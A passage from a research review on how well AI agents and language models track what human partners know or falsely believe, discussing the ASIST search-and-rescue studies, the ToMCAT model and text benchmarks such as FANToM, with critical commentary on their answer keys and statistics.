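The main limitation is that the owner is simulated too. The simulated owner notices everything in view and identifies moved objects by the same method as the robot, so the study measures how well a robot can work out what was in someone's view. In the cooking game, knowing what was in view was not enough to predict what real people would say. Kolb and colleagues acknowledge the assumption, and note that nobody has collected people's answers to situation awareness questions in a realistic home or workplace. The simulated household did produce useful false beliefs, which were rare in the cooking game with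 real people.

Kolb and colleagues also had the robot choose what to tell the owner. It first listed every object that was further than a set distance from anywhere it thought the owner would expect to find an object of that kind. A language model, Qwen2.5-32B, then picked the objects relevant to what the owner wanted to do. Kolb and colleagues tested this for nine activities at six moments in the walk. When the model reasoned about one object at a time, 77% of its choices were relevant, but it found only 41% of the relevant objects. When it was given the whole list at once, only 56% of its choices were relevant, but it found 86% of the relevant objects.

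The researchers prefer the first method because they expect people to mind wrong suggestions more than missing ones. That seems right for a misplaced saucepan, but if the list contained side effects of an agent's work, such as Maya's deleted export files, leaving out six in ten of the relevant ones would be much worse than a few needless mentions. The researchers scored only the suggestions' relevance, using a hand-made list of which objects go with which activity, so the demonstration doesn't show whether the suggestions would have helped anyone.

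### Using behaviour instead of answers

Both the Minecraft and cooking games had to stop for questions. In *HRI-SA*, Senaratne, Attfield and colleagues (2026) object that such questions interrupt the task, miss brief changes in awareness and suffer from faulty recall. In their study, thirty people supervised simulated robots searching a tunnel and a cave for signs of casualties. Sometimes a robot needed help, for instance to get under a low roof. Instead of asking questions, the researchers used the time the person took to deal with the problem as the answer key.

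A program then judged every five seconds, from the person's eye movements, whether they were overlooking something. It detected 89% of the intervals in which they were, with an F1 of 0.68, so a little under half of its alarms were false. Adding simple information about the context raised the detection rate to 92% and the F1 to 0.80. The researchers tested the program on people it had not trained on, so it had not merely learned the habits of particular individuals.

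A delay is an imperfect sign of what someone knows, because a person who notices the problem at once but finishes another job first looks the same as one who hasn't noticed. If Maya does nothing after the agent posts its notice about the time limit, she may not have read it, or she may have read it and had no reason to act. Even when a person hasn't noticed the problem, the delay doesn't show what they believe instead.

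### Asking people to label their thoughts afterwards

Another way to interrupt people less is to have them reconstruct their thoughts after the task. *Humans' ALMANAC* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 25 pairs working on the Map Task. In this standard exercise, a guide describes a route to a follower, who has to draw it on a map that shows the same landmarks as the guide's but not the route. The pairs communicated by text chat and paused only three times, when 25%, 50% and 75% of the route was drawn, to say briefly what they were thinking.

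Afterwards, each person reviewed their own actions, with screenshots and the spoken remark closest to each action as reminders. For every action, they chose labels from fixed lists to describe how clear the shared goal was, whether they had thought their partner understood, and why they had acted. This produced 2,987 labelled actions.

Six language models then predicted a person's next labels from the history of the session, the earlier labels and a profile of the person. When predicting whether people thought their partner understood, the four general-purpose models were right 67% to 76% of the time for followers, but only 34% to 58% for guides. A small model that the researchers trained on part of the data reached 84% for followers but did no better than the others for guides. People's reasons for acting were harder to predict, and the general-purpose models got at most 32% of the guides'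 reasons right.

The higher percentages are less impressive than they look, because people chose "understood and aligned" for about 65% of their actions in the test sessions. A program that always gave this answer would be right about 65% of the time across both roles combined. The general-purpose models' combined accuracy must lie between their scores for guides and for followers, so it is unclear whether they beat that program. Chen and colleagues also used only six test sessions, which they selected to have a similar mix of labels to the training sessions. This helps a model that has learned how common each label is.

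These labels don't cover everything a partner model needs to. They record that a follower thought the guide understood, but not where the follower thought the route went. Two people can both feel understood while picturing different routes. In the test sessions, people labelled only about 3% of their actions "misunderstood or misaligned". Yet across the whole dataset, about a third of the squares in the finished drawings were off the route. Careless drawing explains some of these errors, but others probably come from misunderstandings that neither person noticed.

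Labelling from memory causes further errors. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people may misremember their thoughts or rationalize them. They compared what people said during the pauses with the explanations given later, and scored how similar the two were in meaning. The score was 0.43 when both came from the same person and 0.33 when the later explanation came from someone else at the same stage. The later explanations preserve something of what each person was thinking, although part of the gap could come from habits of phrasing. Hindsight is a particular risk with false beliefs. Once Maya learns that the copying was unfinished, she might sincerely remember having had doubts at 15:30.

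### Letting observers write the answer key

Observers can produce an answer key without interrupting anyone or relying on the participants' memory. *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, 2026) used six recorded dialogues in which a director with a partly incorrect map remotely guided a searcher wearing a head camera through a building. Two people watched the videos. After each of the 1,142 utterances, they recorded any change in what the searcher and the director believed, what each thought the other believed, and what each intended to do. Three language models and another pair of people did the same from the transcripts alone.

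A language model acting as judge then compared each transcript-based record with the video-based one and sorted the differences into four kinds:

- A belief contradiction is a direct conflict, as when the video-based record puts the searcher at a cardboard box and the other record puts them in room 1.
- A false belief is one that conflicts with the known facts.
- An unsupported belief is one that the evidence neither confirms nor rules out.
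- An omission is a belief that appears only in the video-based record.

The judge's instructions define a contradiction this way, but elsewhere Kowalyshyn and Scheutz define it as the searcher and the director holding opposing beliefs. The judge's definition is better because partners sometimes disagree, and an accurate record has to show that.

The researchers checked the judge's work by hand on the first dialogue:

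| Who wrote the record | Differences in all six dialogues | Differences in the first dialogue | Confirmed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without video | about 1,580 | 187 | 98 (52%) |
| Gemma | about 1,270 | 186 | 147 (79%) |
| o3-mini | about 1,250 | 177 | 155 (88%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | about 3,400 | 528 | 383 (73%) |

Almost half the errors that the judge attributed to people in the first dialogue were not errors. Without those, people made the fewest errors, although the judge's original count put them behind two of the three models. Each model judged its own record, while Claude judged the people's. Gemma found only one omission in its own record across all six dialogues, which may mean it judged leniently. The check by hand covered only the differences that a judge reported, so it cannot show how many errors the judges missed.

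The clearest difference between people and the models was in how many unsupported beliefs they recorded. The judge counted about 230 in the people's records, compared with about 450 for Gemma, 650 for o3-mini and 1,510 for Claude. In one case, the searcher said only "yes", and Gemma recorded that the searcher knew where a platform and a cubicle were. If an agent made the same kind of error when Maya replied "ok" to a long report, it would assume that she knew everything in it and have no reason to mention any of it again.

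Some of the models' other errors were unavoidable, because the video-based record includes things that nobody said aloud. The record is also an inference by two annotators. They discussed their disagreements until none were left, so their final agreement of 100% doesn't show how often they initially disagreed.

In *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles*, Zhu, Bradford and colleagues (2026) recorded ten groups in which three people each saw a different side of a Lego structure and told a fourth how to build it. They then measured how closely two annotators, working independently, agreed about what happened. The annotators agreed almost perfectly on what people had said about the blocks, with a score of 0.97 out of 1. The score for gestures was 0.50, mainly because one annotator often noticed a gesture that the other missed, but it rose to 0.85 for gestures that both had noticed.

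Observers can also see misunderstandings that the participants miss. *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue* (2025) presents a way to annotate Map Task conversations by recording separately what the speaker meant by an expression and what the listener took it to mean. This can reveal when two people are using the same words for different landmarks. The researchers annotated 13,000 expressions with help from GPT-5.

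However, outsiders are often wrong about what is in someone's mind. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotions that writers reported in their own texts with the labels that other people and language models gave those texts, and found that the labels did not reliably match the writers' reports. It should be easier to infer which room a searcher thinks they are in from a video than what a writer felt from a text. But a head camera also records things the searcher never noticed.

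## Can an agent detect a false belief planted in a human teammate?

Researchers can get an answer key without questioning anyone by deciding in advance what each person will know. For example, they might give one team member a different instruction sheet without telling anyone. They then know who is likely to be mistaken, and about what, and can test whether an agent infers this from the team's behavior.

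The Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST) programme used this method on a large scale. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded it for four years, and it produced data from 1,160 games of Minecraft, according to ASU News' *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft*. In the first three studies, players searched a damaged building for victims. Agents from universities and companies tried to infer what the players knew and, in the third study, also advised them. The method is still current, although these agents are out of date.

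### Who knows what the beeps mean?

In Study 1, 57 people each played alone. They had ten minutes to rescue as many victims as they could:

- 24 green victims, each worth 10 points and taking 7.5 seconds to rescue
- 10 yellow victims, each worth 30 points and taking 15 seconds to rescue, who died five minutes into the mission

When a player reached a room's door, the screen showed "beep" if the room held only green victims and "beep beep" if it held at least one yellow victim.

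Huang et al. (2023) split the players into three equal groups. One group learned what the beeps meant and how the two kinds of victim differed in value. Another learned only about the victims' value, and the third learned neither. Everyone got the same beeps. Each player played three missions, and four times in each mission the agents had to infer which group the player was in. Three graduate students made the same inferences while watching a video of the player's screen.

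The students were right 61.7% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. Only three of the six agents attempted a comparable task, and they scored 64%, 74.7% and 80%. These agents were also better at predicting whether a player would rescue the victim who had just come into view, with scores of 70%, 76% and 96% against the students' 67%.

The agents had some advantages, however. They worked from an exact log of events and the players' survey answers, while the students had to follow a fast game in real time and could not replay it. The students could hear players say which kind of victim they would save next, but this was sometimes misleading. For example, a player who had just chosen yellow victims might still rescue a green one who would be hard to find again. The agents' scores also came from their own developers.

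Less experienced observers did worse in *Human Theory of Mind Inference in Search and Rescue Tasks*, in which Li, Zheng and colleagues showed recordings of a similar mission to 50 people recruited online. They were right only 46.2% of the time about whether a player knew what the beeps meant. Only one of the three groups of players had learned this, so if the groups were about the same size, always answering "no" would have been right about two-thirds of the time. The observers were right 74% of the time about whether a player knew the victims' value, but always answering "yes" would again have been right about two-thirds of the time.

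Study 1 tested whether agents could detect ignorance, not false belief, since a player who has never learned what the beeps mean doesn't have a false belief about them. Training is also not the same as knowledge. One player who had been taught everything rescued whichever victim came first throughout the first mission, and only began to use the beeps in the second. An observer put this player in the group that had been taught nothing, which was wrong about the player's training but fairly described how the player was behaving.

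### A legend with two meanings reversed

In Study 2, described in *Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence in an Urban Search and Rescue Task Environment*, Freeman, Huang and colleagues (2021) planted false beliefs. They had 64 teams of three play two 15-minute missions each, talking over a voice link. A medic could rescue a regular victim alone for 10 points, but a critical victim, worth 50, needed all three players.

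The researchers gave each player slightly different information. Each player's map showed the victims and rubble in one part of the building that everyone could see on their maps and in another part that only that player could see. The rest was blank. The players also carried numbered blocks that they could leave as signs for each other, with a legend on the screen explaining the numbers. Two players had legend A and one had legend B:

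| Block | Legend A | Legend B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No victim here | Regular victim here |
| 2 | Regular victim here | No victim here |
| 3 | Critical victim here | Critical victim here |

Nobody told the players that their legends might differ. Suppose Red and Green have legend A and Blue has legend B. Red finds a regular victim, leaves block 2 at the door and goes to look for a medic. Blue comes past, takes the block to mean the room is empty, and walks on. As in the Sally-Anne task, anyone who predicts Blue's next move from what is really in the room will get it wrong. Red and Green will also misread Blue's blocks.

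Freeman and colleagues scored the agents on four measures:

| Measure | What the agent infers or predicts | How often | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | The team's final score | Three times per mission | 0 |
| M3 | Which player has which map | Three times per mission | 1/6 |
| M6 | Which player has the reversed legend | Three times per mission | 1/3 |
| M7 | Whether the player with the reversed legend will enter a room after seeing a teammate's block | At every such event | 1/2 |

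For M3, there are three maps to match to three players. The chance of guessing the first correctly is 1/3 and the chance of then guessing the second is 1/2, which leaves only one map for the last player, so the chance of getting them all right is 1/6. For M6, one player in three has the reversed legend. M1 is the only measure that isn't a percentage of correct answers:

M1 = 1 − (typical error in the predicted score / average team score)

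If teams averaged 500 points and an agent's predictions were typically off by 100, the agent would score 0.8. The typical error is the root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes.

Freeman and colleagues kept 24 of the 128 missions for the test and let the developers of six agents use the rest to build and train them. The agents ranged from neural networks to a program that composed a story to explain each player's actions. Three human observers attempted M1, M3 and M6, and two attempted M7. They watched a video that combined a plan of the building, each player's view and the team's conversation.

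The observers beat every agent on every measure. Averaged over the four measures, the observers scored 0.47 above guessing and the agents scored 0.35. The agents were furthest behind on M6 and M7, the two measures that involve false beliefs. No agent was consistently better than the others.

The agents' accuracy on M6 tended to rise during a mission, as the players placed more blocks. Their accuracy on M3 was better than guessing but did not reliably improve. Other researchers in the programme found that players often ignored their maps, so the players' behaviour may have given few clues to which map they had. A weakness of planting information is that the person may never use it. The experimenter still knows what the person received, but the agent has nothing to detect, and the person may not have formed a belief at all.

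M6 has a different problem. Its answer key records the legend a player received at the start, which may not be what the player believes ten minutes later. Teams sometimes noticed the conflict and agreed on one set of meanings, after which nobody was mistaken, but the correct answer to M6 stayed the same. An agent could earn full marks by identifying Blue as the player with legend B while wrongly supposing that Blue still misread the blocks. Maya's agent made a similar mistake when it treated sending her a notice as proof that she knew the new time limit.

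### How ToMCAT identified the player with the reversed legend

Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard built one of the agents, ToMCAT (Theory of Mind-based Cognitive Architecture for Teams), at the University of Arizona. Their paper, *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs* (2021), describes the agent in enough detail to follow its reasoning.

Every second, ToMCAT observes two things about each player: whether a victim is in the player's view, and whether the player has just placed block 1 or block 2. It ignores block 3, which means the same in both legends, and everything the players say. From these observations it estimates four things that it cannot observe:

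- which legend each player received
- which of the three players has legend B, given that exactly one does
- which legend the team as a whole has adopted
- whether each player currently has a nearby victim in mind

ToMCAT assumes that players notice every victim in view. Each second after a victim leaves the view, there is a one-in-five chance that the player stops thinking about them, so the victim stays in mind for about five seconds on average.

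The main part of the model is the probability that a player chooses a particular block:

P(block | victim in mind or not, player's own legend, team's legend)

Each of the three conditions has two possible values, so there are eight combinations. ToMCAT learns a probability for each combination from past missions. It can then use Bayes' rule to infer which legend best explains a block, just as an agent might infer a user's belief from their actions.

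An invented example shows how the estimate changes. It leaves aside the team's legend and assumes that, 80% of the time, players with a victim in mind choose the block that their own legend prescribes. Red places block 2 beside a regular victim, as legend A prescribes. A minute later, Blue places block 1 beside another regular victim, as legend B prescribes.

| | Red has legend B | Green has legend B | Blue has legend B |
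|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After Red's block | 11% | 44% | 44% |
| After Blue's block | 5% | 19% | 76% |

Red's block raises the model's probability that Blue has legend B, even though Blue hasn't done anything yet, because the model requires someone to have it.

A misplaced block can skew the model's estimate even after the player corrects it. If Red accidentally puts block 1 beside the victim and immediately replaces it with block 2, the estimated probability that Red has legend B rises from 33% to 67%, then returns to 33%. If Red had placed block 2 to begin with, the probability would have fallen to 11%. A human observer would see that Red had corrected a mistake, but the model treats the two placements as evidence that cancels out. Soares and colleagues found that players did sometimes replace a wrong block immediately, and that this was one of the situations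 in which ToMCAT made errors.

ToMCAT also made errors when players rarely used the blocks or used them for something else. For example, one player used block 2 to mark rooms full of rubble. Because there were no victims nearby, ToMCAT counted this as evidence for legend B.

Because ToMCAT includes the team's legend, it can account for a player using a meaning that differs from their own legend, but it can also be wrong in more ways. In one mission, a player placed block 2 near victims, as legend A prescribes. ToMCAT at first attributed this mainly to the team's legend, and its estimate of the player's own legend moved in the wrong direction. The estimate recovered as the player kept following legend A. Meanwhile, the model quickly identified a teammate who was following legend B. It cannot represent a team that switches legends during a mission, because it assumes that the adopted legend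 stays the same throughout.

Soares and colleagues used only each team's first mission, because a team that had agreed on a legend would probably keep it for the second. They repeatedly trained ToMCAT on four-fifths of the 52 missions and tested it on the rest. It identified the player with legend B 65% of the time, about twice the rate expected from guessing.

On 12 other missions, which human observers also judged, ToMCAT scored 41% and the observers scored 33%, the rate expected from guessing. The paper describes ToMCAT's accuracy as comparable to people's, but with 12 missions, those scores mean five correct answers for ToMCAT and four for the observers. Random guessing would get at least five right about 37% of the time. The 52 missions are good evidence that ToMCAT can detect the planted difference, but the other 12 show very little about how it compares with people.

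ToMCAT also had information that an agent on a real task would not have. It was given the two possible legends, the meanings they reversed, and the fact that exactly one player had the unusual one. Soares and colleagues acknowledge that in real life an agent may have to discover what kind of difference exists. Maya's agent had no list of facts she might be wrong about, and nobody had told it that she was wrong about anything.

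### How good is the human standard?

Human observers did worse than the agents in Study 1, better than every agent in Freeman and colleagues' test, and no better than chance on Soares and colleagues' 12 missions. Because human performance varies this much between tests, it is a poor basis for claims that an agent has reached "human level".

Another agent from Study 2 shows how easily such a claim can arise. Li, Le and colleagues, in *Sequential Theory of Mind Modeling in Team Search and Rescue Tasks*, tried to infer which legend each player was using at any given time, which is closer to the player's actual belief than M6 is. Their agent worked in two stages:

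1. BERT, an early language model, picked out the remarks in which players discussed the blocks. On new teams, 81% of the remarks it picked were relevant. The researchers assumed that a player's understanding of the blocks could change only at these moments.
2. For each stretch of play between such remarks, the agent counted revealing pairs of events, such as seeing a regular victim and then placing block 2. A neural network used these counts to infer whether the player was following legend A, legend B or something else.

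The network agreed with the researchers' hand labels of the legends in use 70.5% of the time on four missions it had not trained on. Observers recruited online watched the same missions and answered questions about the legends. Their majority vote scored 58.5%, although the best tenth of them scored at least 77.8%. Li, Le and colleagues concluded that their agent had achieved human-level performance.

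But the agent and the observers answered different questions. The observers had to infer which legend each player had received at the start, while the agent had to infer which one was in use. Two-thirds of players started with legend A, so an agent that always answered "A" would be right about 67% of the time at the beginning of a mission. Its accuracy later would depend on how many teams switched legends. Without that figure, it is unclear whether 70.5% is much better than always answering "A".

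Simple rules like this one make a better minimum standard than human observers because they are the same in every study and easy to apply. Human observers are still useful as a second standard, especially if they receive the same evidence as the agent. If both the observers and the agent miss the false belief, the evidence may not be enough to detect it.

### When the agents gave advice

In Study 3, the agents went from observing the players to sending them messages during the missions. The 111 teams each had one of six agents, a human advisor or no advisor. Each team consisted of a medic, an engineer and a transporter, and played two missions.

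The advisors did not clearly help. Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues (2023) report in *Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions* that even teams with a human advisor did not perform significantly better than teams with none. Teams that worked with the researchers' own agent had the lowest scores. That agent is a poor test of partner models, though, because it had no direct model of the players or the building. It relied on general measures of teamwork, such as how much effort the team was making and how often players failed to respond to requests.

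These comparisons are also unfair to some of the advisors. Pynadath and colleagues note that their teams tended to score lower on tests of gaming skill taken before the missions. Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and colleagues (2026), in *TRIBE*, later sorted the missions into eight groups by what the players talked about, and ranked the groups by average score. Of the 28 missions without an advisor, 16 were in the best three groups and none were in the worst. For Pynadath and colleagues' agent, only 9 of 28 were in the best three. Jalal-Kamali and colleagues conclude that the teams without an advisor were stronger to begin with. But the players had these conversations while the advisors were sending messages, so the advice could have affected how a mission was grouped. The skill tests are better evidence that skill was unevenly split between the teams, because the players took them beforehand.

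*The Role of Artificial Theory of Mind in Supporting Human-Agent Teaming Interactions* (Williams, Bendell and colleagues, 2023) examined the messages the agents sent to people. About 14% of the messages explicitly described a player's state of mind or needs, usually with a phrase such as "it seems you". Another 30% were encouragement. In the second missions, teams that received more messages about states of mind had lower scores (a correlation of −0.29) and rescued fewer critical victims (−0.24).

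Williams and colleagues suggest that the messages may have interfered with the players' own understanding of each other. It is at least as likely that struggling teams received more of them, since an agent tells a player "it seems you need some help" when something is going wrong. The proportion of a team's messages that described states of mind had almost no correlation with its score (−0.08), which is hard to explain if the messages did the harm. The researchers also did not check whether the agents' descriptions were true. Messages that wrongly tell players what they are thinking could be useless or annoying, but that would not show that accurate ones are too.

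The content of the advice may matter more than whether it mentions anyone's state of mind. According to *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action*, messages helped when they gave factual information to the right person at the right time, while messages meant only to motivate people worsened performance. An agent would use a partner model to choose that person and time. *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration* describes the advisors favourably and suggests they could be especially valuable to weaker teams. Adam Fouse, whose company Aptima took part in the programme, told ASU News that the agents' ability to provide the right information at the right time was "a bit limited".

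### Did the players need anyone to reason about minds?

Nikolos Gurney, who worked on one of the advisors, has since argued in *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the tasks were at fault, because players could do well without much social interaction and agents with theory of mind therefore had little to contribute. On this view, reasoning about other minds takes time and computing power, and is worthwhile only when people have different information and the situation is complex enough for that to matter.

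The evidence is indirect because Pynadath and colleagues, whom Gurney cites, did not compare agents that had theory of mind with otherwise similar agents that lacked it. Their finding about the human advisor is suggestive, since a person can presumably reason about other people's beliefs. But short messages from an outsider might also fail because players are too busy to read them.

The objection matters most for the team scores in Study 3. A team's score can show the value of detecting false beliefs only if those beliefs lower the score and the advisor can correct them. But in Study 3 all the players had the same legend for their blocks, so the false belief planted in Study 2 was gone. An agent that had learned to find the player with the reversed legend had no use for that skill by the time it was allowed to give advice. Study 3 therefore could not show whether correcting such a belief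 helps a team.

M1 never required reasoning about beliefs, because an agent can predict the final score largely from the points so far, and this gets easier as time runs out. In M3, players could manage without their maps, which helps to explain why the agents' accuracy did not reliably improve during a mission.

If players enter most rooms whatever block is at the door, an agent can also do well on M7 by always predicting that they will enter, and the guessing rate of 1/2 is then too low a standard. Li, Zheng and colleagues point out that many different accounts of what a player believes can lead to the same predicted action, so a correct prediction is weak evidence of an accurate partner model. M7 would be more convincing if it counted only the doors where the two legends lead to opposite predictions, and compared the agent with one that assumed every player had legend A.

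M6 does best here. One player received legend B whether or not the team needed help, so an agent can do better than chance only by using evidence about the players. It might learn that block 1 beside a victim goes with legend B without understanding belief in general. That would be a serious flaw in a test of whether machines have theory of mind, but a partner model only has to match what the person believes. In practice, though, an agent trained to recognize two legends has learned nothing that would help it with Maya's query time limit.

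Gurney also proposes judging agents by how accurately they represent another's knowledge, separately from whether they predict or improve behaviour. Measures such as M6 already come close to this, and would come closer if researchers asked the players near the end what they thought the blocks meant. The answer key would then include the players' beliefs as well as their instructions.

Planting a belief at the start leaves out the false beliefs that people develop on their own. In Li, Zheng and colleagues' study, eight players thought aloud as they searched. The share of their remarks that might contain a false belief, such as about where they were or which rooms they had searched, rose from 17% in the first half of a mission to 35% in the second. One player had searched every room but couldn't remember where the remaining victims were, and had to go back and check. An ASIST-style answer key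 would not include that gap in memory, because no experimenter planted it. The belief planted by the reversed legend is also not a stale one, because it never matched what the player's teammates meant.

### Language models on the ASIST data

Researchers have run newer language models on the ASIST data, but for other purposes. Jalal-Kamali and colleagues gave Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B information about their eight groups of missions and asked it to name each group's communication style. It labeled the lowest-scoring group "Good Communication", and its labels began to reflect performance only after the researchers told it how the groups ranked. They tested only this model, which is well behind current ones. *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (2025) had language models play the team members in an ASIST rescue scenario and compared the simulated teams with the human ones.

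Neither study asked a language model what the players believed. There seems to be no published result for a current model on M3, M6 or M7. The nearest equivalent is Kowalyshyn and Scheutz's study, which used recordings of different search teams and relied on human annotators for its answer key. The ASIST data are public and include transcripts of what the players said, which ToMCAT did not use. A language model could use a player's question about what block 1 means as direct evidence that the legends conflict, and could also recognize when the team resolved the conflict.

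## Do language models keep track of who missed an update?

Researchers mostly test language models on text. The model reads a story or a conversation in which some people miss part of what happens, then answers questions about who knows what. These tests are easy to run because nobody has to pause a game or interview a player. The story should determine what each character knows.

### Someone leaves and comes back

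Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023), in *FANToM*, built 256 conversations around missed updates. In one of them, Kailey goes to get a coffee while the others discuss Linda's new dog, a golden retriever, and then she rejoins them. A language model wrote the conversations. GPT-4 then picked out what the absent person had missed and turned it into three kinds of question, each in two formats:

| Kind | Question | Correct answer | Formats |
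|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? | She doesn't know the breed | Free answer; choice of two |
| Answerability | Who can correctly say what breed the dog is? | Linda, David and Sally | List of names; yes or no for each person |
| Information access | Who knows that Linda has a golden retriever? | Linda, David and Sally | List of names; yes or no for each person |

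For an answerability question, the model has to find the answer and then work out who heard it. An information-access question supplies the answer, so the model only has to work out who heard it. The wrong answer to a belief question shares more words with the conversation than the right answer does, so a model that only matches words will tend to choose it.

All these questions depend on the same fact about who heard what, so a model that has understood the conversation should get all of them right. Kim and colleagues therefore report a strict score, the percentage of question sets in which every answer is correct. To compare models with people, they use a version of this score that leaves out the free answers. In 2023, GPT-4 chose the right belief 73.3% of the time, when guessing would score 50%. But it listed the right people less than 40% of the time, and its strict score was 12.3%, compared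 with 87.5% for people.

Under the strict score, a model that got each of five questions right 92% of the time would pass only about 66% of sets if its errors were unrelated. People scored between 91% and 94% on single questions and still passed 87.5% of whole sets, because their mistakes were concentrated in a few sets. We would expect this pattern from readers who answer every question from one understanding of the conversation.

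The human figure is rough because eleven students answered only 32 sets between them. They got 28 completely right, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 95%. The students also skipped the yes-or-no questions, which Kim and colleagues considered redundant for people. The models had to answer those too, so they had more chances to make a mistake.

The scores above come from excerpts covering the time around someone's absence. When GPT-4 received the whole conversation instead, its strict score fell from 12.3% to 4.5%. Telling it to reason step by step raised the scores to 26.6% on excerpts and 15.4% on whole conversations.

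*Perceptions to Beliefs* (2024) explains that some FANToM conversations have the others tell a returning person what they missed. A model that assumes anyone who left the room knows nothing about what happened while they were gone would answer wrongly in those cases, though it might do well in the rest. FANToM is less useful for testing stale beliefs. Kailey, for instance, had no earlier belief about the dog's breed that could go out of date.

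### How much better are newer models?

In a June 2026 rerun, newer models answered 174 of FANToM's 870 question sets, chosen to preserve the original mix. GPT-5.5 had the highest strict score, 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. The models did best when choosing between two stated beliefs, but still did much worse than people at identifying who knew a given piece of information.

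This is a large improvement on 12.3%, but part of it may come from changes in the test. GPT-4's 26.6% with step-by-step reasoning is a fairer starting point, since newer models usually reason before they answer. The grading also changed. Kim and colleagues used software that looked for particular words and measured how similar two sentences were, while the rerun used a small language model, GPT-5.4-nano, as the judge. Such a judge can accept a correct answer in unexpected wording, but it can also make mistakes. The human score still comes from the original grading.

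The newer models' errors followed two patterns. In the first, a model treated latecomers as knowing things they had never heard. For example, a character called Josue described volunteering in a village in Ecuador before Nathaniel joined the conversation, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered as if Nathaniel had heard the story. In the second, a model didn't treat someone as knowing something without explicit proof. Cash was present when Tatianna explained how she had used her own difficulties to help others, and heard Jada respond to her, but GPT-5.5 didn't count Cash as knowing this without a direct statement.

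Kim and colleagues found a similar trade-off in 2023. When asked to list the people who knew a piece of information, models erred mostly by including people who didn't. Step-by-step reasoning reduced that error but made most models leave out more of the people who did know.

For an agent, the first error is usually more harmful. Maya's agent made this error about the time limit, so it had no reason to mention the limit again. The second error leads an agent to repeat what its partner already knows. A single repetition does little harm, but on a long task, repetition can make it hard to notice the one item that the person missed.

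*Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, October 2026) reports tests of some later models on nine text benchmarks, including 1,805 two-option questions from FANToM. On the FANToM questions, GPT-5.6-Luna scored 72.2% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 61.8%. Surprisingly, a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 scored 77.6%. The models had to reply with only an option's label, and GPT-5.6-Luna ran at a low reasoning setting, so the scores probably understate what the newer models can do with more reasoning. The scores also can't be compared with the rerun's 67.4%, because models earned credit for each question separately.

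### When the answer key is wrong

FANToM's answer key assumes that people know what others said while they were present and nothing said while they were away. This assumption is doubtful in a conversation found during the June 2026 rerun. Collin describes his family's New Year's Eve tradition to Elena, who then leaves. Nina arrives later and says that she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. It is therefore unclear whether Collin thinks that Nina knows about the tradition.

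The correct answer, according to the key, is no, because Nina wasn't there when he described it. The model answered yes, because Collin seems to have mistaken Nina for Elena. On the most natural reading of the conversation, the model is right. Its answer was marked wrong even though it attributed a false belief to Collin without sharing that belief, which is the skill the test is supposed to measure.

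The confusion probably comes from how Kim and colleagues generated the conversations. To introduce a character, they told the language model that the character "comes back after leaving the conversation", apparently even if the character was new. In one of their published samples, a man called Alec says he is back although he hasn't appeared before. According to the answer key, he doesn't know about an absent friend's investments, but a reader who believed him might think he had heard about them earlier.

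Kim and colleagues paid people to check the answers to the two-option belief questions for errors, and removed about 8.6% of the question sets as a result. The reviewers did not directly check the lists of who knew what.

Other benchmarks have similar problems. BigToM consists of short stories about what characters believe and do. Chung and colleagues dropped 50 of its questions because the stories left out the event the answer depended on. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) also uses a version of BigToM that was corrected after earlier researchers found errors in the original.

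Readers can disagree about what a text implies, even without an outright error. Chung and colleagues had three people independently answer 249 questions from the nine benchmarks. For 219 of them, at least two people chose the same answer, and that answer always matched the answer key. For the other 30, or 12%, no two people chose the same single answer. All 249 were questions that one of the tested models had answered "correctly", so disagreement may be more common among the questions that models get wrong.

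A difference of a few points between two strong models therefore means little, especially on a strict score, where one wrong answer in the key can make a model fail a whole set of questions. A sensible fix is to have several people answer each question from the text alone and keep only the questions they agree on. Graders could also read the model's explanation, which would have exposed the problem with Collin and Nina. But a fluent explanation can make a wrong answer look reasonable, so explanations are safer for finding errors in the key than for awarding points.

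When the partner is a real person, unlike Collin, a researcher can settle many of these disputes by asking. For example, a researcher could ask Maya what she thinks the time limit is.

### Tracking knowledge without a prompt

FANToM's questions are directly about knowledge and belief, which gives the model a cue about what to look for. *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes this cue in two tasks built from stories people had posted online.

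The first task is to predict what a character will do next. In one story, Mark throws a stick for his dog, Rufus, who runs into the trees and stops beside an injured person. Mark sees none of this and calls the dog. The correct answer is that he will look for Rufus rather than phone for help, because he doesn't know that anyone is hurt. The task has 500 such questions, and the stories average 93 words.

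In the second task, models judge whether a story contains a logical error. Half of the 1,000 stories do, because a character acts on something they couldn't know. In one story, a girl called Beatrice helps an old woman with her chores and privately thinks of this as "secret witch training". Nobody tells the Duke about this, but when he finds Beatrice after she has run away, he forbids any more "secret witch training". GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 all reported that the story was consistent.

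| | Next action | Finding faulty stories |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69% | 68% |
| People | 92% | 76% |

The human scores come from only two people, who answered 50 questions per task. In the second task, some models gave mostly the same answer regardless of the story. GPT-4o labeled nearly every story consistent and caught only 10% of the inconsistent ones. Gemini 3 Pro caught 86% of them, but it also wrongly flagged 72% of the consistent stories.

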